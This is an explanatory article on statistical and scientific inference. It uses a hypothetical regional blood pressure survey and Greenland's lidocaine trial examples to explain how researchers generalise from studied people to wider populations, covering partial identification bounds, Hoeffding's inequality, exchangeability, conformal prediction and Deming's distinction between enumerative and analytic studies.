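# Statistical and scientific inference: from a studied population to a general claim

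## From the people studied to a general law

Statistical inference means using a probability calculation to reason from data to an unknown quantity. Scientific inference is broader and means reasoning from all the available evidence to a general statement about how the world works. A typical paper in medicine, psychology, economics or epidemiology (the study of who gets which diseases and why) involves both. The researchers observe particular people at a particular time, run a calculation on the records, and publish a conclusion about people in general. Statisticians have worked with competing accounts of what justifies this generalization since the early twentieth century.

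A made-up survey is enough to show where the difficulty lies. A health department observes 5,000 of the 1,000,000 adults in its region and finds that 1,500 of them, or 30%, have some outcome, say high blood pressure. People might then make any of these claims on the strength of the survey:

- Of the 5,000 adults, 30% have high blood pressure.
- About 30% of the region's million adults have it.
- Whatever process produced these records gives an adult high blood pressure with a probability of about 0.3.
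- About 30% of adults in the next region have it, and about 30% of adults here will have it in ten years.
- Eating a lot of salt causes it.

The 5,000 people are the *studied population*, the particular people or cases that a study observed. Their recorded history is sometimes called the "study experience". The claim about them comes from counting and needs no probability calculation, though it can still be wrong if the blood pressure cuffs were faulty or the department lost some records. Every other claim on the list concerns something the department did not observe.

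### The region, and a distribution behind it

The region's adults form a *finite population*, a definite set of units that someone could in principle list. If the department wants to know about them, they are also its *target population*, the people its conclusion is meant to be about. The department has studied 5,000 of these adults, leaving 995,000 unstudied.

Survey statisticians have a standard method for this step, which Kline and Masten (2025), in *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, trace to Jerzy Neyman's work in 1923. The method is to describe the finite population, the procedure that selects people from it, and the values an estimate would take across all the samples the procedure could have selected. The simplest procedure is *simple random sampling*, in which every possible group of the chosen size has the same chance of selection. With four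 people, a, b, c and d, and a sample of two, each of the six possible pairs has a one in six chance. Under this procedure, the sample percentage averaged over all possible samples equals the population percentage.

Any one sample will miss the true percentage by a little. For 30% of 5,000 people, the typical miss, called the standard error, is about √(0.3 × 0.7 / 5,000), or 0.65 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% *confidence interval* of 28.7% to 31.3%. If the department drew many simple random samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the region's true percentage. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that the 95% describes the long run of intervals, not any single one, and holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct.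 One assumption here is that the people the department picked actually turned up.

A researcher making a claim about a process may have no special interest in this region's million adults, and regard them as the people the process happened to produce this time. The researcher then imagines them as a sample from a *superpopulation*, a hypothetical and usually infinite population. In a 1908 paper quoted by Kline and Masten, the statistician who devised the t-test, writing as Student, assumed a sample from an indefinitely large population and added in a footnote that this population "need not actually exist".

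A closely related notion is the *data-generating distribution*, the abstract probability distribution from which the data are assumed to be samples. Researchers usually also assume that the observations are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from the same distribution. Repeated tosses of one bent coin nearly satisfy this assumption. Blood pressure records fit it less well, since two adults from one household share meals and often genes, and adults who came to the clinic in January may differ from those who came in July. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, observe that machine learning researchers routinely state the i.i.d. assumption while knowing it is an idealisation. A weaker assumption is *exchangeability*, the judgement that the order or identity of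 the units makes no difference to the probabilities one assigns to them.

In the survey, the interval for the distribution's 0.3 and the interval for the region's percentage are almost identical, which is one reason people seldom notice that they are intervals for different quantities. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (Bai, Shaikh and Tabord-Meehan, 2024) treats the superpopulation calculation as an approximation to the finite-population one, good when the sample is a vanishing fraction of the population. Here the fraction is half of one percent. The two calculations give different results if the department examines all million adults and again finds 30%. The region's percentage is then known exactly, so its interval shrinks to a point. There is still uncertainty about the distribution, for which the same formula gives an interval of roughly 29.9% to 30.1%. Whether that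 second interval refers to anything is disputed.

### Causes

Suppose the department also asked about diet. Of the 5,000 adults, 1,000 eat a lot of salt, and 400 of these (40%) have high blood pressure, compared with 1,100 of the other 4,000 (27.5%). The gap of 12.5 percentage points is a fact about the studied population, just as the 30% is. The claim that salt *causes* high blood pressure depends on how many of the heavy salt eaters would have had it on an ordinary diet, which nobody recorded.

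Statisticians give each person two *potential outcomes*, Y(1) with the exposure and Y(0) without it. The causal effect for that person is Y(1) − Y(0), and one of the two numbers is always missing. So a causal claim goes beyond the records even when it is only about the 5,000. Kline and Masten use the same mathematics for the missing potential outcomes of people in a study and the missing records of people outside it, because both are missing entries in a table.

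Using the other 4,000 adults to fill in the blanks for the salt eaters can mislead, because the salt eaters may be older or heavier, in which case age or weight produces part of the gap. Epidemiologists call this *confounding*. The classic remedy is *random assignment*, in which a coin flip or a computer determines who gets which treatment, so that age and weight don't affect the assignment.

Random sampling determines who enters a study, and random assignment determines which treatment each participant gets. Msaouel, Lee and Thall (2023) argue in *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* that random sampling supports statements about the population, whereas random assignment supports comparisons between treatments. A study can use both, as when a researcher draws voters at random from an electoral roll and then randomly picks which of them get a letter urging them to vote. Clinical trials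 almost never use both. They enroll a *convenience sample*, made up of patients who arrive one after another, meet the entry criteria and agree to take part. The health department's survey, even if it sampled at random, did not assign people to eat different amounts of salt.

*Randomization, Statistics, and Causal Inference* (Greenland, 1990) shows the value of random assignment with an example. A hospital admits 1,000 heart attack patients and gives lidocaine to 500 of them, chosen at random. Within 72 hours, 100 of the 1,000 die. If the drug has no effect on anyone, the same 100 patients die however the hospital divides them, and only the split of those deaths between the two groups can vary. One would expect about 50 in each. Greenland supposes that 30 of the deaths fall in the lidocaine group, and calculates that fewer than one in 10,000 of the possible ways to choose 500 patients out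 of 1,000 would put 30 or fewer there.

Because the hospital assigned the drug at random, every division of the patients was equally likely, so the proportion is also a probability. It is the *P value* for the hypothesis that the drug does nothing. Greenland and colleagues define a P value generally as the probability that a chosen summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed, if every assumption used in the calculation were correct, including the hypothesis under test. A small P value is therefore evidence against the assumptions taken together, and does not by itself show which of them is false. The lidocaine trial needs few assumptions, since the hospital knows how it assigned the drug. The calculation uses only the 1,000 patients.

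The lidocaine P value and the survey's first confidence interval both rest on randomization that was actually carried out. Inference is *design-based* if its probabilities come only from such random sampling or random assignment, and *model-based* if they come from an assumed data-generating distribution. *Inference with weights* (Hartman, Hazlett and Sadeghpour, 2026) distinguishes approaches by what would be different if researchers ran the study again. A design-based analyst imagines the same people with the same potential outcomes and a new randomization. A model-based analyst may keep the people and their treatments the same and imagine new random noise in their outcomes. An analyst with a superpopulation in mind imagines that different people might have been in the study, and so has to add a further term to the uncertainty.

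The quantity being estimated also changes. Ding, Li and Miratrix (2017), in *Bridging Finite and Super Population Causal Inference*, write τ<sub>S</sub> for the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over the people in the experiment and τ for its expected value in the superpopulation. An experimenter usually has one estimate for both, and a paper that reports "the effect" without specifying which one it is reporting leaves the reader to guess.

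### Other places and later years

*Internal validity* is the degree to which a study's result is correct for the people in it. Random assignment protects it, while confounding, faulty measurement and patients dropping out threaten it. *External validity* is the degree to which the result holds outside the studied population and setting. A study can have high internal validity and low external validity, but hardly the reverse, because there is little point in applying a wrong result elsewhere.

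The Physicians' Health Study was a randomised trial of aspirin and heart disease among American male doctors. When its preliminary results came out in 1988, the investigators remarked on how few participants had died of cardiovascular disease. They asked whether aspirin would also benefit doctors who had been unwilling or ineligible to join, and American men who were not doctors. Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues (2025), in *Transporting*, use the trial to distinguish two terms that people often confuse. *Generalisability* concerns extending the result to the wider population of male doctors from which the trial recruited, while *transportability* concerns extending it to men who could not have joined because they were not doctors. To *transport* an effect is to calculate it for a target population from a study of a different population, under stated assumptions.

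The department recruited for the blood pressure survey from the region's current adults. It recruited nobody from the next region, and it could not recruit from the region's adult population ten years on, which will include people who are now children. Even a perfect random sample of today's million adults would not help it generalize to either group. The problem is acute in clinical trials because, as Msaouel and colleagues point out, patients keep entering a population when they fall ill and leaving it when they recover or die, while the available treatments also change.

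Treatment effects may still apply to a new population better than percentages do. Average survival can differ a good deal between a trial's patients and those in an ordinary clinic, but Msaouel and colleagues would still carry over the *difference* between two treatments if the disease works by the same mechanism in both groups. This can fail when there is an *effect modifier*, a characteristic, such as age, on which the size of a causal effect depends. If a drug does more for the old than for the young, its average benefit will be larger in a population older than the trial's, even when the trial and the later calculation contain no mistake.

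### The question

The records of the 5,000 adults cannot establish any of the wider claims on their own, because they are compatible with any blood pressures among the other 995,000. A wider claim needs something added, such as knowledge of physiology or of how those adults came to be in the survey, or a belief that other people resemble them. The disagreement is about what researchers should do given this, and there are five main positions, some of which can be combined.

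Greenland's 1990 paper is a source for the strictest of these views, that the statistics of most studies describe only the people studied, because nobody sampled or assigned those people at random. The usual practice in economics and much of statistics is to treat the data as draws from a hypothetical distribution and to make claims about that distribution. Höltgen and Williamson deny that any such true distribution exists, at least for data about people and societies, and want researchers to reason directly about finite populations. Rothman (2014), in *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions*, holds that generalising in science means arriving at a correct statement about how nature works, not extrapolating from a sample to its source. Webster-Clark and colleagues represent a more recent line of work, in which researchers name a target population, state the assumptions that connect it to the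 study, and calculate what the result would be in that population.

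## Why nothing follows about unstudied people without an assumption

All five positions accept that the records of studied people establish nothing by themselves about anybody else. The classic argument comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and a shorter version of 1748. In Hume's example, every loaf of bread with a certain appearance has nourished us so far, and we expect the next one to do the same. Hume accepted that people reason like this, but asked what reasoning could take them from the old loaves to the new one.

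Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, sets the argument out as a dilemma. The inference about the next loaf presupposes what Henderson calls the Uniformity Principle, that cases we have not observed resemble those we have. Pure reasoning cannot prove this principle, because its opposite is not a contradiction. Anyone can imagine a loaf that looks like all the others and poisons the person who eats it. Nor can we prove it from experience, because expecting nature to stay uniform on the grounds that it has been so far already assumes that the future will resemble the past.

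Hume concluded that custom, not reason, leads us to expect the next loaf of bread to nourish us. Of the many philosophers who have replied, some doubt that a single principle underlies every inference, but they still hold that each inference needs an assumption of its own, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) recount in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*.

Two populations can match on every studied case and differ on all the others. A health department could hold the same 5,000 survey records in two regions, even if none of the other 995,000 adults has high blood pressure in one region and all of them do in the other. Any method that uses only those records gives the same answer about the unsurveyed adults in both regions, so it must be badly wrong in at least one.

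### Bounds without assumptions

The economist Charles Manski made a method out of this. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, splits the population's share into a part that the researchers observed and a part that they did not:

share in the population = (share among the observed × fraction observed) + (share among the unobserved × fraction unobserved)

Three of the four numbers on the right are known. The share among the unobserved could be anything from 0 to 1, so the two extremes give the limits:

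- lowest: 0.30 × 0.005 + 0 × 0.995 = 0.0015
- highest: 0.30 × 0.005 + 1 × 0.995 = 0.9965

Without an assumption about the people it did not examine, the department can conclude only that between 0.15% and 99.65% of the region's adults have high blood pressure. The limits are 99.5 percentage points apart because the department did not examine 99.5% of the adults. It would have to examine half the region's adults to narrow the gap to 50 points. A better analysis of the same records could not narrow it, because the records are consistent with every percentage in the range.

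Illinois was in almost this position early in the COVID-19 pandemic. By April 6, 2020, the state had tested about 0.5% of its population. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, calculated that without assumptions, the possible range for the share of people ever infected was more than 99.5 percentage points wide. They then assumed that the infection rate was no higher among untested people than among tested people, which was plausible because people generally needed symptoms or contact with a known case to get a test. With an allowance for infections that the tests missed, this assumption narrowed the range to between 0.1% and 51.7%. If the department had recruited at clinics, where people with high blood pressure are more likely to be found, the same assumption would cap the region's share at 30%.

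Researchers usually make the much stronger assumption that the unobserved people are just like the observed ones, which makes the answer exactly 30%. Manski points out that when this assumption concerns only the missing outcomes, no data of the kind collected could refute it. He proposes a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", which holds that stronger assumptions make an inference less credible.

### What random sampling adds

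Suppose now that the department chose its 5,000 adults by simple random sampling and examined every one of them. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 then gives a far narrower range, with no assumption about how high blood pressure is distributed in the region. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025), a computer science paper, gives a version for sampling without replacement, meaning that nobody can be picked twice. For a yes-or-no outcome, the probability that the share in a sample of *n* people misses the population's share by ε or more is at most

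2 × exp(−2*n*ε²)

Setting this to 5% with *n* = 5,000 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 10,000), or about 0.019, so the department can report 30% plus or minus 1.9 points. The previous section's interval was narrower, at plus or minus 1.3 points, because it relied on a bell-curve approximation and on the spread estimated from the sample. Hoeffding's margin is valid for any region and any sample size.

The formula does not include the size of the population, so a random sample of 5,000 gives the same margin for a country of 100 million as for a region of one million. Population size matters only when the sample is a large part of the population. *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (2013) describes a refinement by the statistician Robert Serfling that would reduce the margin to about 1.4 points if the region had only 10,000 adults.

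The two extreme regions remain possible even with random sampling. In a region with only 1,500 cases among a million adults, a random sample of 5,000 would contain an average of 7.5 of them. It could contain all 1,500, but Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability below one in 10<sup>386</sup>. The records also don't show whether this sample is among the 5% or fewer whose estimates are off by more than the margin.

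The department still needs an assumption, but it is now about the department's own procedure, which it can check much more easily than an assumption about 995,000 strangers. This helps only to the extent that the department managed to carry out the procedure. Suppose it drew 6,000 adults at random and 1,000 refused. Among the 6,000, the share with high blood pressure is 25% if none of the refusers has it and 41.7% if all of them do. Adding Hoeffding's margin for a sample of 6,000 gives a range of about 23% to 43% for the region, and the refusals account for nearly all of its width.

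### Averaging over every possibility

The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, show that no method of learning from data does well on every possible set of unstudied cases.

Suppose each of four adults either has high blood pressure or does not, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possibilities for the group. A learner, meaning any rule for turning data into a guess, uses the results for three of the adults to guess the fourth. One learner guesses whatever most of the three have, and another guesses the opposite. For each of the eight possible patterns in the first three adults, the fourth either has high blood pressure or does not, and each learner is right in one of those two cases. Each learner is therefore right in eight of the 16 cases, and so is one that ignores the data.

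Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. If so, cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the model that does best on held-back data, would have no more formal justification than choosing the model that does worst.

Critics of this averaging object that counting all 16 possibilities equally assumes the fourth adult's blood pressure is a fair coin toss, whatever the first three adults' results. In a 1995 passage that Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, Rao and colleagues wrote that such an average describes "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

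The equal weighting looks neutral in the small example, but in the survey it is a strong assumption about the region. Nearly all the ways of distributing high blood pressure among a million adults give a share very close to 50%, just as nearly all long runs of fair coin tosses come out close to half heads. A department that weighted them all equally and found high blood pressure in 30% of its 5,000 adults would still conclude that 49.9% of the region had it, give or take a tenth of a point, and would attribute the lower share in its sample to chance.

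Other weightings favor some learners over others. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that a "free lunch" exists if simpler patterns get more weight. If three adults have high blood pressure, such a weighting would give more weight to the pattern in which a fourth also has it than to the one in which the fourth does not, so the learner that follows the majority would do better.

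Wolpert knew of the objection and answered that different weights could as easily favor one algorithm as another, so anyone using an algorithm has to show that the real weights suit it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert should instead have to justify the uniform weights, because his claim of equivalence depends on them. They also see no good reason to suppose that the universe has a probability distribution over learning problems at all.

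Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker result that needs no average. For any learner that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well. If the first three adults have high blood pressure and the fourth does not, a learner that predicts the majority outcome is wrong about the fourth, and one that predicts the opposite is right. The result shows only that every such learner is biased towards some situations over others. They compare it to the first half of Hume's dilemma, since it rules out proving by mathematics alone that a method will succeed.

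### Rare values and the mean

A researcher might assume that the data are independent draws from a single distribution, but nothing about the distribution's shape. Hoeffding's inequality shows that this is enough to estimate a share with a known margin of error at a chosen confidence level. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that it is not enough for the mean of a quantity with no upper limit.

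Suppose the department wants to know the mean yearly medical cost per adult, and that one possible distribution has a mean of $5,000. A second possible distribution is the same except that each draw has a one-in-100,000 chance of being a bill for $100 million, which raises the mean to about $6,000. A sample of 1,000 draws from the second distribution has a probability of 0.99999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 99%, of containing no such bill, in which case it could just as well have come from the first.

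This defeats any test of whether the mean is at least $5,500. If a test correctly rejects this hypothesis 80% of the time when the mean is $5,000, it wrongly rejects it at least 0.99 × 80%, or 79%, of the time on the altered distribution, where the hypothesis is true. A test that wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time can therefore correctly reject barely more than 5% of the time. Making the huge bill rarer and larger removes even that small difference. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi, 2026) states the general result that if a test of a one-sided hypothesis about the mean has an error rate of at most α for every distribution with a finite mean, its chance of detecting a false hypothesis is also at most α. A researcher could do as well by ignoring the data and rejecting at random with probability α. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) includes the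 corresponding result that a confidence interval valid for all such distributions has infinite expected length.

An upper limit on the values makes inference possible again, though not always useful. If the department knows that no bill exceeds $100 million, Hoeffding's inequality applies, but the margin for 1,000 draws is about $4.3 million either way. If the department knows only that costs cannot be negative, the data can support a claim that the mean is at least some amount, because rare bills that the sample missed can only raise it. Zhu and Duchi construct tests for such claims. A claim that the mean is *at most* some amount still needs an assumption about large bills that nobody has seen.

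### Exchangeable people

Researchers who distrust the idea of a hidden distribution sometimes start instead from exchangeability, which assumes only that the order of the units doesn't matter. The statistician Bruno de Finetti showed how close this is to the usual assumption.

A bag holds two bent coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 40% of the time. Someone draws a coin without looking and tosses it forever. The order of the results doesn't affect their probability, so the tosses are exchangeable. They are not independent for an observer who doesn't know which coin it is, because each head makes the 40% coin more likely. The chance of heads is 30% on the first toss, and 33.3% on the second if the first was heads. De Finetti's theorem is that *every* endless exchangeable sequence has this structure, as if someone had picked a distribution by chance and then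 made i.i.d. draws from it. *More Uses of Exchangeability* (2009) describes judging an endless sequence exchangeable as logically equivalent to treating it as i.i.d. draws from an unknown distribution and assigning probabilities to what that distribution might be.

The equivalence fails for finite groups. Suppose exactly one of two adults has high blood pressure, and each is equally likely to be the one. The pair is exchangeable, but the two adults never have the same result. Two i.i.d. draws with probability *p* give the same result with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is always at least one half, so no mixture of such draws can reproduce this pair.

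The equivalence nearly holds, though, for a small part of a large group. *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) proved that if *n* units are exchangeable and each has one of *c* possible values, the distribution of any *k* of them is within 2*ck*/*n* of a mixture of i.i.d. draws. For 5,000 of a million adults and a yes-or-no outcome, the bound is 2 × 2 × 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.02, so treating the 5,000 records as such a mixture changes no probability about them by more than two percentage points. For all million adults the bound is 4, which is no restriction because probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

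Judging all million adults exchangeable also restores the 1.9 points, because the 5,000 can then be treated as a simple random sample, no matter who picked them or how. But the figure now depends on a belief about all the adults, including the 995,000 whom nobody examined, instead of on a randomization that the department carried out. That belief is hard to defend if the department recruited at clinics. In *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, Vovk (2025) repeats Leibniz's objection to the i.i.d. assumption, made in letters to Jacob Bernoulli, that probabilities do not stay constant because causes change.

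### Distribution-free is not assumption-free

Statisticians call a method *distribution-free* if its guarantee holds whatever the shape of the distribution. Such a method can still make other assumptions, which readers can easily miss. Conformal prediction, a technique for putting limits on the next observation, is an example.

Suppose the department has blood pressure readings from 99 adults and wants an upper limit for one more. If all 100 adults are exchangeable, the new reading is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of the 100, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five highest. The department can predict that the new reading will not exceed the fifth-highest of the 99 existing ones, and it will be right at least 95% of the time. This calculation doesn't assume that the readings follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

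Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability. Its guarantee covers a 100th adult who is exchangeable with the other 99, but it doesn't hold if that adult comes from a region where people have higher blood pressure. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proves that any prediction method whose guarantee holds for all exchangeable distributions must be a form of conformal prediction. This gives people who accept exchangeability a strong reason to use the technique, but it doesn't support the assumption itself. Later data can sometimes count against the assumption. *WATCH* (2025) treats an extreme new reading as evidence that the distribution has shifted, but by then the department has already made its prediction.

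### More data and more computing power

Bahadur and Savage's result concerns finite samples, and endless draws would eventually reveal the mean. In other cases even endless data would not be enough. Sosa and Betancourt (2026) use such cases in *Statistics in the Age of AI* to argue that computing power has limits of the same kind.

Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if it has the same value in any two states of the world that produce the same distribution of observable data. In the survey with refusals, the share of the region's adults with high blood pressure is not identified. Suppose that one in six adults would always refuse an examination, and that a quarter of all adults would accept one and have high blood pressure. The share is then 25% if no refuser has high blood pressure and 41.7% if all refusers do. Both cases would produce the same distribution of records, however many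 people the department invited.

Sosa and Betancourt prove that no method can converge on the right answer in both regions. With enough data, such a method's answers would almost always be close to 25% in one region and close to 41.7% in the other. But the records have the same probabilities in both regions, so the method's answers do too, and they cannot almost always be close to two different numbers. The proof applies to every method, so although Sosa and Betancourt expect AI to take part in every stage of statistical work, even the most capable AI system could not get around this limit.

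Sosa and Betancourt say that new information from the study's design, stronger assumptions, evidence from elsewhere, or a different question can help, as can reporting the whole range of answers that fit the data, which Manski recommends. The department could persuade some of the refusers to come in, or look up their medical records. An AI system could suggest and evaluate such options, but in their account it could not choose among them from the distribution of the observable data alone.

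## The view that statistics speaks only for the people studied

One way to deal with the missing assumption is to claim less. On this view, P values and confidence intervals have their textbook meanings only if someone sampled people or assigned treatments at random, because otherwise nobody knows the probabilities they depend on. A randomized trial then supports a probability statement about its patients. Most other studies don't support such a statement even about their own participants, and their statistics only summarize the data.

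In a 1990 paper, Greenland argues for this using imaginary trials of lidocaine, a drug that doctors gave to heart attack patients to try to prevent deaths in the first few days.

### Two patients and a coin

The smallest trial enrolls the next two heart attack patients to reach the hospital. The first is so ill that death within 72 hours is certain with or without lidocaine. The second has a mild attack and will survive either way, so the drug has no effect on either of them. When the first patient arrives, the researcher tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, only the first patient gets lidocaine, and if it lands tails, only the second does.

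If the coin lands heads, everyone on lidocaine dies and everyone without it survives, so the difference between the two death rates is +1. If it lands tails, the difference is −1. The true effect is 0, so both results are as wrong as possible. But they are equally likely and average to 0, so statisticians call the estimate *unbiased*.

The coin toss also gives a P value. If the coin lands tails, the drug looks perfectly protective, and the P value is one half, the probability of a result that favorable if the drug does nothing. This can be calculated from the coin toss alone, without knowing how the hospital got these patients or whether they resemble any others.

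The tiny trial also shows that randomization does not make two groups alike. One patient is dying and the other is not, so the confounding is complete however the coin lands. But randomization makes the probabilities of different amounts of confounding known, and researchers can make severe confounding as improbable as they like by enrolling enough patients.

### A thousand patients

The larger trial has 1,000 patients, with 30 of the 100 deaths among the 500 on lidocaine. Its P value is a matter of counting allocations. The number of ways to choose 500 patients out of 1,000, written C(1000, 500), has 300 digits. If the drug does nothing, the share of them that put exactly *A* of the 100 dying patients in the lidocaine group is

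C(100, *A*) × C(900, 500 − *A*) / C(1000, 500)

Adding up these shares for every *A* from 0 to 30 gives the P value of less than 0.0001.

This proportion is a probability only because the random choice made every allocation equally likely. Greenland interprets it as the probability that, if the drug does nothing, randomization would produce at least this much confounding in the drug's favor. The proportion would be the same even if these 1,000 patients were the least typical in the country.

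Statisticians call this kind of calculation a *randomization test*. This one is Fisher's exact test, named after R. A. Fisher. Fisher also described data as samples from hypothetical infinite populations, but this test needs no such population. Its hypothesis is that the drug has no effect on any patient. If that is true, each patient's missing potential outcome equals the recorded one, so the researcher can fill in the whole table.

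Suppose instead that the doctors decided who got lidocaine, and that the records were the same. The proportion of allocations that give such a result is still below 0.0001, and statistical software would print the same P value, but the allocations are no longer equally likely. If the doctors favored patients with a good chance of recovery, allocations with few deaths in the lidocaine group were more likely than the others. The true probability of such a result could be far above 0.0001 even for a useless drug. In the two-patient case, a doctor who gives lidocaine only to people who would die without it will always get the result that makes the drug seem deadly.

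The proportion is still somewhat useful as a description because it roughly indicates how much a result depends on a few of the doctors' decisions, but even then it can mislead. In another of Greenland's examples, all five patients on lidocaine survive and all five patients not on it die. If the drug does nothing, only one of the 252 possible allocations gives this result, so the P value is 0.004. Swapping one treated patient with one untreated patient raises it to 0.10, and a second swap raises it to 0.50.

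Greenland also considers the statistician Paul Meier's suggestion to interpret the statistics of nonrandomized studies as a best case. Suppose the 95% limits for a relative risk, the ratio of the risks in two groups, are 0.5 and 5.0. A reader learns that a lot would be uncertain even if people had been randomly assigned to the groups. If the limits are 4.0 and 6.0, the suggestion helps much less, because the reader learns only that there would have been little uncertainty with random assignment.

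### Standard errors for the people studied

The design-based formulas for standard errors also depend on whom the claim is about. For a simple random sample of *n* people out of *N*, the variance of the sample average (the square of its standard error) is

(S² / *n*) × (1 − *n*/*N*)

where S² is the variance of the outcome in the population. The second factor is the *finite population correction*. In the blood pressure survey it reduces the standard error only from 0.648 to 0.646 percentage points. If the department examined half the region's adults, the correction would take 29% off the standard error.

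Neyman's 1923 paper has the corresponding formula for τ<sub>S</sub>, the average effect among the *n* people in an experiment. If *n*<sub>1</sub> people get the treatment and *n*<sub>0</sub> do not, the variance of the difference between the two groups' averages is

S<sub>1</sub>²/*n*<sub>1</sub> + S<sub>0</sub>²/*n*<sub>0</sub> − S<sub>τ</sub>²/*n*

Here S<sub>1</sub>² and S<sub>0</sub>² are the variances of Y(1) and Y(0) among the *n* people, and S<sub>τ</sub>² is the variance of their individual effects. Researchers who want the average effect in a superpopulation instead, and who regard the *n* people as independent draws from it, use

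V<sub>1</sub>/*n*<sub>1</sub> + V<sub>0</sub>/*n*<sub>0</sub>

where V<sub>1</sub> and V<sub>0</sub> are the superpopulation's variances. This version subtracts nothing. A different draw of *n* people would have had a slightly different average effect, and that extra uncertainty is, on average, exactly the amount that Neyman's formula takes off.

Nobody can calculate Neyman's last term from the data, because nobody sees both potential outcomes of the same person, so Neyman left it out. The resulting estimate is too large on average unless the treatment has the same effect on everybody, as *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) explains. Without the last term, the estimated standard error is the same for both purposes.

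In the lidocaine trial, death rates of 6% and 14% give a difference of 8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.9. Suppose that 6% of all 1,000 patients would have died with the drug and 14% without it. The drug then saved some patients and made no difference to others, so its effects varied. Neyman's full formula gives a standard error of about 1.7 points if the drug caused no deaths, and about 1.3 if it caused as many as those death rates allow.

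The usual 95% interval, from 4.3 to 11.7 points, is therefore wider than it needs to be for a claim about these patients. *Bridging Finite and Super Population Causal Inference* gives a general proof that, in experiments of this kind, the superpopulation formula yields standard errors that are valid for the people in the experiment, though possibly too large, even if nobody sampled them from a larger population. A researcher who accepts the strict view can keep the usual calculation and limit the claim to the people studied.

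### Looking for Framingham's parent population

Epidemiologists can seldom randomize what they study. The Framingham Heart Study, which began in Massachusetts in 1948, found a very small P value for the association between smoking and heart attacks. Nobody assigned smoking at random, so this P value cannot refer to the hypothesis that smoking does not cause heart attacks. Epidemiologists can instead imagine the study's smokers and non-smokers as random samples from two larger groups, together called the *parent population*, and take the P value to refer to a difference between those groups, whatever its cause.

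Greenland tries to identify who would be in the parent population. The study's white men born in 1900 might be a sample of all white American men born that year and still alive in 1948. But heart disease rates differ a lot among European nationalities, and Framingham's men were often of English and Irish descent, while men in Minneapolis were often of Scandinavian descent and those in Milwaukee of German or Polish descent.

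The men are hard to treat as a sample even of eastern Massachusetts, because that population includes the old English families of the North Shore and Boston's recent Greek immigrants, few of whom had any chance of being in the study. Each further restriction answers one objection but leaves a smaller and stranger population. Greenland ends up with a gerrymandered collection of "Framinghamlike" communities, perhaps not much larger than the town itself, and limited to a few years because heart disease rates were changing.

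Even this population doesn't work, because about a third of the people the investigators invited declined or dropped out. The investigators cannot show from the study's records that these decisions had nothing to do with smoking or heart disease. Greenland doubts that imprecise information about such an artificial population should interest anyone more than precise information about the people in the study.

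Another possibility is that chance operates within each person, so that all treated patients have one probability of survival and all untreated patients have another. Greenland calls this assumption absurd. It is false if even one risk factor, such as age, varies within a group, and hardly any study measures all the important risk factors.

Greenland still ranks Framingham among the most informative studies in the history of epidemiology, and argues only that its value did not come from random sampling or assignment. The argument shows that the random sampling assumption is false for Framingham, but not how far off the resulting intervals are. Many useful calculations rest on assumptions that are not exactly true. Greenland's own remedies allow for imperfect assumptions. They include more tables and graphs, models with explicit terms for known sources of bias, and repeating an analysis under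 different assumptions to see which findings hold.

### Deming's two kinds of study

The statistician W. Edwards Deming, best known for his work on industrial quality, came to a similar view from problems in industry and farming. Deming (1975), in *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, distinguishes *enumerative* studies, which guide action on the material studied, from *analytic* studies, which guide action on the process that produced it. Testing samples from a shipload of ore to decide what to pay for it is enumerative, while comparing two varieties of wheat to decide which to plant in future is analytic.

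The way to tell them apart is to imagine examining everything. Testing the whole shipload would settle the price, apart from testing errors, but harvesting every plot in the wheat trial would not settle what to plant next year. Puts, Salgado and Daas (2024), in *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics*, recount an earlier example of Deming's, in which a machine makes bolts and a worker packs them in boxes of 100. The number of defective bolts in a box is fixed, and anyone can find it by checking all 100. How often the machine makes a defective bolt is a different question, because it concerns a random process that will go on to make more bolts.

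Deming thought that a statistician could make the sampling error in an enumerative study as small as the client wanted, but could not compute the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic study, because the exact conditions of an experiment never recur. He wrote that no statistical method can extrapolate from a drug trial to longer use of the drug or to other patients. When an airline told him that nine of its new aircraft would have completed 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before entering service, he asked how past tests could cover all future conditions.

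Gerald Hahn and William Meeker took up the distinction in 1993. They wrote that statistical inference in an analytic study needs the additional "critical (and often unverifiable)" assumption that the process of interest is statistically the same as the one that produced the data.

Deming did not want people to stop making such decisions. In one case, two years of tests on a railway showed little correlation between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average weight of iron ore pellets per car. Statistical theory gave no basis for predicting that this would continue, but the railway's engineers and accountants were confident it would and found the result useful.

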